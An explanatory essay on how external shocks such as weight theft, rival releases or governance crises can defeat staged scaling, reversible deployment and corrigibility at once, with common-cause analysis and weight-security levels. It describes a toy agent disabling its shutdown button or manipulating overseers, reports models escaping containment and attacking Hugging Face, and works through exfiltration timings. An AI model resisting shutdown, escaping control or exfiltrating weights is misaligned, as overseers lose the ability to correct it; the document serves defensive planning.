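# External shocks that remove several AI correction options at once

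## Why one event can defeat several ways of correcting AI mistakes

Developers of advanced AI expect to make mistakes with it, and most of their safety plans amount to noticing and fixing those mistakes before the harm is irreversible. A correction option is any means of doing this, and the plans rely mainly on three. In staged scaling, a developer raises a model's capability in small planned steps and tests it between them. In reversible deployment, the developer releases a model in a way that allows access to be limited, changed or withdrawn later. Corrigibility is the AI system's own disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by its legitimate overseers.

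An external shock is an event that originates outside the model's own behaviour and changes the conditions a correction plan depends on. For example, a thief might copy the model, or a rival might release a stronger one. Some shocks remove only one correction option, but the worst remove all three at once, which matters most if some mistakes with AI allow no second attempt.

### The first critical try

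The best-known argument that there are such mistakes is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. It argues that alignment, the work of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, has to succeed on the "first critical try", which is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky did not deny that people can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that nobody would survive the most important error to learn from it. The list also argues that the leading developer has limited time to succeed, because computing hardware is everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. It predicts that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world,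 five others will be able to.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, found the phrase "first critical try" imprecise. In one sense, a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. So the worry has to be the narrower one that, with AI, practice at low stakes will not teach enough about behaviour at high stakes.

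Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for, roughly, the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Once any system has this ability, safety depends on what the AI chooses to do rather than on what it can do. One AI agent might have the ability alone, which Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent. Several agents might have it only if they coordinated, or they might succeed without coordinating because each tried to seize power at around the same time. Carlsmith separates attempts made within a short period from attempts spread over a long one, because a long period gives people time to contain each attempt before the next.

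AI agents that have no contact with each other would almost never all act in the same week by chance. But a war or natural disaster could improve every agent's odds of success at once, prompting them to make nearly simultaneous attempts without coordinating.

How worrying this is depends on how much people can learn from earlier, survivable tries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything before it". Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from experiments. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, Yudkowsky argued that earlier learning can help a lot and still not be enough. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that operated on Mars for six years. Its engineers knew that no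 technician could ever reach it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to manage its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive another update.

Some readers who commented on the essay pointed out that an analogy with a space probe can't settle how far experience with today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, since the disagreement is about degree. Anyone testing a correction plan can leave that question open, because even people who share Christiano's optimism are counting on trial and error to continue for long enough, and an outside event can cut it short.

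### What each correction option contributes

Staged scaling means increasing AI capabilities in small steps and checking the results after each one. The steps have to be small enough that a mistake at any one of them is survivable, and the checks have to be good enough to catch it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 applies a version of this using capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Sometimes scaling pauses between steps. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026), OpenAI was then keeping advanced training on pause while it established alignment benchmarks.

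Testing before release can miss a model's faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Other faults appear only once ordinary users have the model. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the example of developers who train a model to give answers that users approve of, then discover after deployment that it flatters them.

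Reversible deployment is for mistakes of this sort. Whether a developer can reverse a deployment depends on who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users can only send requests and receive answers, and the developer can swap in a repaired version or cut off someone's access. If the developer releases an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

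Tests and recalls both get much harder if the system works against them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explained in *Corrigibility* why a capable AI might do this. A system can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. They define a corrigible system as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it builds new systems or modifies itself. According to Nayebi (2026), corrigibility is attractive because nobody has to specify all of human values first.

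Turning that into a goal for a machine is harder than it looks. Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They gave it one score for doing its task if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. To illustrate their proof with made-up numbers, suppose the task scores 10, shutting down scores 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. The agent then expects 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it expects 9, so it does. If shutting down scores 20 instead, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, if necessary by behaving alarmingly. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives in this toy model. Even so, none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and ten years later *Corrigibility Transformation* still reported little progress on goals that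 are both useful and corrigible.

Each option is weak, but together they can make up for one another's failures. Tests between steps can show whether a system accepts correction while it is still too weak to resist. Withdrawal deals with problems the tests missed, and corrigibility keeps the system from defeating the tests or the withdrawal. In theory, a mistake becomes permanent only if all three fail.

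The ways of correcting AI mistakes depend on the same five conditions, including exclusive control of the weights and someone with the power to halt the AI. If someone steals the weights, the developer can still withdraw its own service, but that doesn't affect the stolen copy. The thief can retrain that copy to refuse shutdown or to obey only the thief. The developer's precautions then apply only to its own model.

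### Common-mode failure

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 is a clear example. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat, and the plant's cooling systems depended on electricity for power or control. The plant could draw on the grid and on emergency diesel generators, with batteries for instruments and controls. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how these power sources failed. The earthquake cut off the grid, and the generators started as designed within about a minute. The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, distribution panels and batteries. Five of the six units lost their main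 power within five minutes, and three of those lost battery power shortly afterwards. Three reactors melted down. Gil notes in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, written for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that the generator room was closer to sea level than at other Japanese plants.

The flood removed the means of detecting problems as well as the means of fixing them. In Unit 1, the loss of power triggered a failsafe that shut down an emergency cooling system. With their control panels dead, the operators at first assumed that the system was still running. Their emergency manual covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, and it was written for a working control panel.

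The one generator that kept working at Fukushima was air-cooled and stood above the flood level. It served Unit 6, and by the next morning workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well. An extra generator of the ordinary kind, placed lower down with the others, would have flooded too. *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the advocacy group SONE, gives the IAEA's recommendation that layers of defence be independent and diverse enough that a single hazard does not challenge them all at the same time.

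A short calculation shows how much is at stake. If three safeguards fail independently, each with probability 0.1, all of them fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now add a shock that has probability 0.05 and removes all three. Either the shock happens, or it doesn't and the safeguards fail by themselves:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

The risk is about fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shock. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show which improvements reduce the risk most. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable lowers the total only to 0.050. Adding a fourth safeguard that is no more reliable than the others but that the shock can't disable, like the generator at Unit 6, lowers it to about 0.005.

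Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to alignment techniques. If ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, which is worse than using a single technique with a one in a hundred chance of failing. Dung and Mai check seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Very high capability, or a sudden jump in capability, undermines four of the techniques, including the standard method of training on human ratings, and they mark a fifth technique as unclear. They call the analysis exploratory, and it covers only methods of training and design, not monitoring or release policy.

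Safeguards can also fail together without an external shock if their makers share a blind spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of the same program, written in three languages by five coding agents running 23 models. They found substantial common-mode failure, which suggests that one AI checking another may not be an independent safeguard.

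Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more hopeful about layered checks. It proposes half a dozen or so "largely-independent" checks for misalignment, none of them reliable alone, and expects that no early human-level model could evade them all. When a check finds something, the developer rewinds part of the training and tries again. This is a serious answer to models that hide their faults, but Anthropic concedes that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, the plan needs competitive and regulatory conditions that leave developers enough time. All the checks depend on those conditions, which can worsen without any model misbehaving.

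### The shocks

Five kinds of external shock threaten correction plans in this way:

- Theft or a leak puts a model's weights in the hands of people whom the developer does not control.
- A rival releases a powerful model with weaker safeguards, and the pressure to keep up shortens everyone's tests. (OpenAI's 2025 framework, The Decoder reported, lets the company adjust its requirements in such a case, provided that overall risk does not rise.)
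- An algorithmic breakthrough turns what the developer planned as a small step in capability into a large one.
- An international crisis pushes a government into a crash program, a state-backed effort that puts speed ahead of cost and ordinary review.
- A governance crisis inside a developer, such as a fight over who runs it, leaves nobody both able and willing to order a halt.

A governance crisis inside the company counts as an external shock because "external" here means outside the model, not outside the company. Directors can fall out over money or strategy while the model behaves exactly as its tests predicted. No test of the model would have given warning of the quarrel, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented it. But if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, that is a failure of the model rather than an external shock, even though the result may look just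 like a theft.

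## How to test a correction plan against a shock

A plan for correcting AI mistakes rests on beliefs about the future, for example that nobody will steal the model and that the developer will have time to test it. Testing the plan against a shock means working out which of those beliefs the shock would make false, and what the developer could still do afterwards. There are six steps:

1. List the correction options in the plan.
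2. Write down what each option assumes about the world.
3. Mark the assumptions whose failure would sink the plan.
4. Imagine a particular shock and cross out every assumption that it breaks.
5. Record what each option can still do, and how long that would take.
6. Choose warning signs to watch for, and decide what to prepare now.

This procedure is adapted from Assumption-Based Planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning by extending current trends into the future, which helps little when the world changes as abruptly as it did at the end of the Cold War.

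### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, count an assumption as important if planners would have to change the plan significantly if it proved false. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed these assumptions "load-bearing". There are fewer of them than you might think. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and it had spent a lot of money preparing to do so. But it would have operated the same way if it had fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the whole plan was in trouble if they weren't.

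Planners often leave the load-bearing assumptions unstated. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them implicit, and among the examples in the 1993 report, only the implicit ones were arguably important. To find them, the team looked for choices in the plan and asked what would have to be true for each choice to be right. A decision to favour attack over defence reveals a lot about an army's assumptions, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals nothing, because no army would choose to train bad ones. Similarly, an AI developer's promise to build safe systems reveals nothing about its assumptions, but a decision to test every model for three months shows that it believes it can spare three months.

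The method failed on one Army document, a list that ranked equipment projects without considering their cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so it contained no hard choices and revealed no useful assumptions. A safety plan has the same defect if it names every known safeguard but doesn't specify which ones the developer would drop if time ran short.

People who know the plan well are best at finding its assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at imagining events that would break them. For the Army study, they told 16 experts to imagine having slept for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the future world before guessing what the Army did in it. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible. Someone testing an AI plan could run the same exercise with diplomats or security specialists, asking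 them to imagine a much shorter sleep.

The evidence that this method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans assumed an economic boom. Dewar's team pointed out the assumption in late 2000, and the market fell before the company had fully considered that it might be wrong. Dewar concedes that the number of surprises the method has prevented is hard to measure. The method is best seen as a way to find questions that planners have overlooked.

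### The five conditions

For plans to correct AI mistakes, the load-bearing assumptions come down to five conditions:

- Exclusive control of the weights means that nobody can run or alter the model without the developer's permission.
- A lead over rivals means that the developer can spend time on tests and repairs before anyone else releases something as capable.
- Predictable steps means that the developer knows roughly how capable its next model will be, and can have suitable tests and safeguards ready.
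- Someone with the power to halt means a person or body with the authority, the information and the technical means to stop training or withdraw a model, and the willingness to do it.
- Working levers outside the developer means that courts, regulators, cloud companies or others can act if the developer can't or won't.

Each correction option needs some of these conditions more than others. In the table, "essential" means the option fails without the condition, and "helpful" means it still works but covers less of the danger.

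| Condition | Staged scaling | Reversible deployment | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control of the weights | Helpful: anyone with a copy can train it further without tests | Essential: the developer can't recall a copy | Essential: anyone with a copy can retrain it or give it orders |
| A lead over rivals | Essential: tests between steps take time | Helpful: withdrawal achieves less if users can switch to an equally dangerous model | Helpful: a rival's model may not accept correction |
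| Predictable steps | Essential: each step has to be small enough to survive a mistake | Helpful: a much stronger model may do lasting harm before anyone withdraws it | Essential: the disposition has to carry over from the tested model to the next |
| Someone with the power to halt | Essential: a failed test has to stop the next step | Essential: somebody has to order the withdrawal | Essential: somebody has to give the correction |
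| Working levers outside the developer | Helpful: regulators can hold rivals to the same tests | Helpful: cloud companies can cut off copies on their machines | Helpful: a court can remove an overseer who gives harmful orders |

A shock can make corrigibility useless to a model's legitimate overseers, even though corrigibility is a property of the model itself. A stolen copy of a corrigible model is still corrigible, but it has little besides its training and the messages it receives to identify its legitimate overseers. A thief who controls both is in practice its overseer, so the model accepts the thief's corrections. The same is true if someone improperly takes over the developer and gets its passwords.

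Training the model to refuse corrections from the wrong people helps only if it can recognise them. A model that judges whose corrections to accept might refuse its proper overseers by mistake. Someone who steals the model can also try to train the refusals away.

### Searching for shared causes

All three options require the power to halt, so a plan that loses that power loses all three, however different they look. Nuclear engineers use common-cause analysis to find shared dependencies like this one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has concluded from operating experience that, in general, common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

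Analysts begin by grouping components that share a feature, such as their design, their surroundings or the people who maintain them. They then ask how that feature could make the components fail together. Two pumps from different manufacturers belong in the same group if one crew services both, because the crew could make the same error on both. At Fukushima, the shared feature that mattered for most of the generators was their low position.

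Analysts can also put numbers on the problem. Suppose that each of two pumps fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. The chance of losing both pumps is then

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about eleven times higher. The fraction of failures with a shared cause, here a tenth, is known as the beta factor. Estimating it takes records of many failures, and common-cause failures are rare, so countries pool their data. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report on one such collection.

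Nobody has comparable records for AI developers, so a beta factor for a correction plan would be a guess. A tester can still search for common features by asking which safeguards run on the same servers, rely on the same monitoring model or need the same executive's approval.

Common-cause analysis also corrects a weakness of Assumption-Based Planning for this purpose. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to imagine one failed assumption at a time, because M assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, which is 31 for the five conditions. They allow exceptions where a combination clearly matters, but combinations are the main concern with external shocks. Planners can address this by starting with the shock and crossing out all the conditions it breaks together.

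### Scoring what is left

After the shock, each safeguard is intact, lost, weakened or delayed. If a rival's release pushes a developer to cut its testing from eight weeks to two, the tests are weakened rather than lost, since they still catch some faults. If two groups of directors each claim to run the company, the power to halt may be delayed for a month while a judge decides between them, but it then works as well as before.

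"Weakened" is the easiest score to misuse because it can cover anything from a minor nuisance to near-uselessness. It is useful only if the tester also records which mistakes the safeguard would now miss. Each score also has to refer to a particular danger. If a copy of the model is stolen, withdrawal is still "intact" for faults in the developer's own service but "lost" for the stolen copy.

"Delayed" means little without a deadline. A correction arrives in time only if

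time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

If a halt has to wait a month for a judge, the tester should treat the wait as a delay when the harm would take a year to become irreversible, but score the power to halt as lost when the harm would take a week. A modest safeguard that works within an hour may therefore be more useful than a strong one that takes a month.

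Real timings can differ a lot from planned ones. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained access to the internet during training. The incident tested the company's ability to stop a model, although it was a containment failure rather than an external shock. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Detection took only about a tenth of the total time, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

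OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That limit covers only the last stage, the time to act, so if managers spend a day arguing about whether to stop the model, the correction takes just over a day.

### Warning signs and hedges

In the last step, the tester goes back to the assumptions that the shock broke and looks for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption is becoming more or less secure. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For an AI developer, tightening security around the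 weights is a shaping action, and an agreement with cloud companies to look for stolen copies and refuse to run them is a hedging action.

Good signposts are specific and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues retell how the oil company Shell, while considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, worried that a more open Soviet Union might flood Europe with cheap gas. Its planners named people who might lead such an opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Shell got the sign it was watching for in 1985, when Gorbachev made Aganbegyan chief economic adviser. For an AI developer's lead, a rival's model matching the developer's own on a test both must take would be a better signpost than "growing competition".

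A developer can't take every precaution at once, so it has to decide which can wait. Under RAND's rule, a precaution can wait if the developer is likely to get a warning that leaves enough time to act, or if it could still act quickly enough after an assumption in its plan failed. Otherwise, the developer should consider acting now. Security belongs in this second group, because a thief may copy model weights without anyone noticing, and rebuilding a company's security takes far longer than copying a file. A message to customers can wait, because someone can write it in an afternoon.

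Some hedges make the feared event more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal, which gives you a head start but may also provoke an attack. A developer might hedge against losing its lead by announcing that it will relax its safeguards if a rival does. Rivals who hear this may expect a race and cut their own tests first.

### How such tests go wrong

A common error is to count safeguards as separate when they depend on the same things. For example, a plan might list an emergency shutdown and a procedure for withdrawing access as two safeguards, although both need the same engineers and the same login system. The tester can find this error by listing the people, machines and permissions each safeguard needs and checking for entries that appear under more than one safeguard.

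Testers also tend to assume that the developer notices the shock at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Common Dreams, Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack, and OpenAI established that its models were responsible only after investigating. A thief who wants to stay hidden could be even harder to trace. This error shows up as a timeline that starts with the developer's response and omits who discovers the shock and how.

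Testing one shock at a time is a reasonable start, but scenario exercises show that real shocks can set each other off. A plan may pass every separate test by relying on the same fallback each time. For example, a developer might count on its government to help pursue thieves, but the theft itself might persuade the government to start a crash program and keep the model running. If the plan uses the same fallback in several tests, the tester should try pairs of different shocks, and five kinds of shock make only ten such pairs.

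The last error is to treat a written commitment as a working capacity. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove inadequate. Such conditions are worth having, but they don't show that anyone could carry out the halt. Even a safeguard that a developer has built and recently improved may fail. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient by September. A sign of this error is that the only evidence for a safeguard is a document. Better evidence is a record of when someone last used or rehearsed the safeguard and how long it took.

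Developers are starting to write fuller safety arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An external shock changes that context. An argument that a model is safe on its developer's servers, under its developer's monitoring, doesn't apply to a copy on someone else's servers.

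## Theft or leakage of model weights

When someone copies a model's weights, the developer no longer controls everything people do with the model, and its plans for correcting mistakes depend on that control. The developer still has the original weights and its service keeps running, so its customers may never notice the theft or leak.

### What the developer loses

As long as a model runs only on the developer's servers, every request passes through them, and the developer can keep records, which can make up for other failures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't block any traffic from its human-feedback vendors, whose workers rate the model's answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned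 off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, but Anthropic still had transcripts. It searched them afterwards and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It couldn't do that for a stolen copy, because the transcripts would be on the thief's computers.

The developer cannot withdraw or repair a stolen copy of the model. If researchers discover a dangerous fault a month after the theft, the developer can fix its own model, but the thief decides what happens to the stolen copy. Publishing the fault may help the thief exploit it.

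Some safeguards aren't part of the weights, such as the separate filters developers often run to block dangerous requests and answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with broader filters and kept Mythos for invited organisations. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore in effect have Mythos.

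The model's training gives some protection, since the model may refuse a harmful request even without a filter. However, a thief can train it further until it stops refusing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could then distribute the unrestricted version widely. Corrigibility doesn't protect against a thief either, since a stolen corrigible model accepts the thief's corrections. It is still better in one respect than a stolen model that resists correction, because at least somebody can turn it off.

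The developer may also lose the lead that gave it time for slow steps such as testing. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend three of those months testing its next model. If the rival steals the current model, it catches up in a day, and the developer is ahead only by its unreleased work. The developer's managers would then see three months of testing as a much greater competitive risk, even though the next model is as dangerous as before.

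### How attackers could take the weights

Developers and standards writers describe their defences using a framework from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. An attacker could also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with a supplier's equipment, or carry out an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

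A strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. If a developer encrypts its weights perfectly on one system but keeps a less secure copy on another, a thief can take the less secure copy.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

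| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who accessed what |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking without a particular target | Weights only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
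| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data that the hardware enforces, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The team judged that eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. A company can therefore defend itself well against criminals without considering those eight. RAND also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's levels and draws on US government specifications for secure rooms and radio-shielded enclosures.

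The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. They also disagreed about limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some insisted on and others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Even a developer with every SL4 measure in place can't be confident of stopping the attackers SL4 describes.

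### What developers achieve in 2026

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. The controls are meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-backed hackers who attack many targets without singling out Anthropic.

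The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who are the people best placed to take the weights. The term covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. That makes sense for a standard designed around chemical and biological weapons, because a capable state already has experts who can make them. It makes less sense for a correction plan, because a state that learns nothing new about weapons can still take away the developer's lead by stealing the weights.

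The same exclusions applied in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that month that no frontier developer, including itself, was secure against such attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems as closely as its own, but its admission about itself is credible because a company has little to gain by making it.

Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Blocking other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers), also makes theft more attractive. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a US government warning that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large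 scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI systems that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including research on AI itself. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone because developers with weaker protections might move ahead.

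In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as rigorous as today's, but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It has built prototypes of isolated environments to test how much they slow its staff, and it plans to run some models in them soon. This is faster progress than it expected in May, when it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. However, it put little work into the physical security these environments would need.

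Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, but it aims to complete a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. If the capability arrives that early, Anthropic may have a model that needs SL4 security before those improvements are finished, and it hasn't said that they would meet SL4.

### How long copying takes

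The size of the weights gives developers one natural advantage. A thief who gets into the right system still has to move a very large file out of it, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes. The time needed is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second the copy takes

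8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, a hundred times slower, it takes about nine days.

Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. An unusually large flow of data is also a warning sign, and security systems can block it.

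The delay helps only if the developer notices the copying and stops it in time. OpenAI needed about two and three-quarter hours to stop the research model that reached the internet in September 2026. A thief with a gigabit connection could have copied the whole terabyte in that time, with half an hour to spare. At ten megabits per second, the thief would have had about 1 percent of it, and an incomplete set of weights is usually little use.

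A thief can copy the weights faster by shrinking the file first. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding it to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. The smaller file takes about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second, or a little over two days at ten megabits per second. A thief could instead copy slowly to try to hide the transfer in normal traffic. At a hundredth of the ten-megabit rate, the full-size file would take about two and a half years to copy, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

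RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits like these. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views may be possible because systems differ in how much data they need to send. Ten megabits per second is enough to send roughly 200,000 words of plain text every second, so a system that sends out only text can work under a strict limit, but researchers who need to move large files between data centres can't. Each exception for them also gives a thief a faster route, and no limit on network traffic stops someone from carrying out a storage drive.

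Outsiders can't tell how strict Anthropic's limits are now. Its August 2026 report lists them among ten security controls, but ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. A tester inside the company should ask for the actual rate, the list of exceptions, and the results of the last exercise in which someone tried to copy the weights out.

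### Leaks, unauthorised use and stolen code

News reports may describe several quite different events as the theft of an AI model, and they leave the developer with different options.

In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and began sharing its weights with approved researchers. Within two weeks, someone had put them online for anyone to download. Many people outside Meta already had the weights, so nobody had to break into the company to get them. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites a second, more debatable case from January 2024, when the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance.

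Unauthorised use of a model is much easier to reverse than theft of its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. They used it to access several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that the contractors never had access to the weights. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the access, which it could then end because the model was still on its own systems.

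Thieves may steal a developer's code instead of its weights. Microsoft confirmed in March 2022 that hackers had taken some of its source code. If thieves took the code a developer uses to train its models, they could learn how to build something similar, but they would still have to gather the data and pay for the training. The developer could still withdraw its model, but it couldn't make the thieves forget what they had learned. RAND considers methods much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

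As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of outsiders breaking into a leading developer and stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most persistent attackers also usually stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them.

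Companies may also keep quiet about the breaches they do discover. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public. OpenAI's reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a government. The hacker apparently didn't get any algorithms or training data either. The public learned of the breach only from press reports the following year.

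Some made-up numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that someone has secretly stolen a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would have become public by now one time in four. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent. You would have to be much more confident that thefts come to light before the lack of reports could justify leaving theft out of a plan.

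### Whether a thief also needs scarce chips

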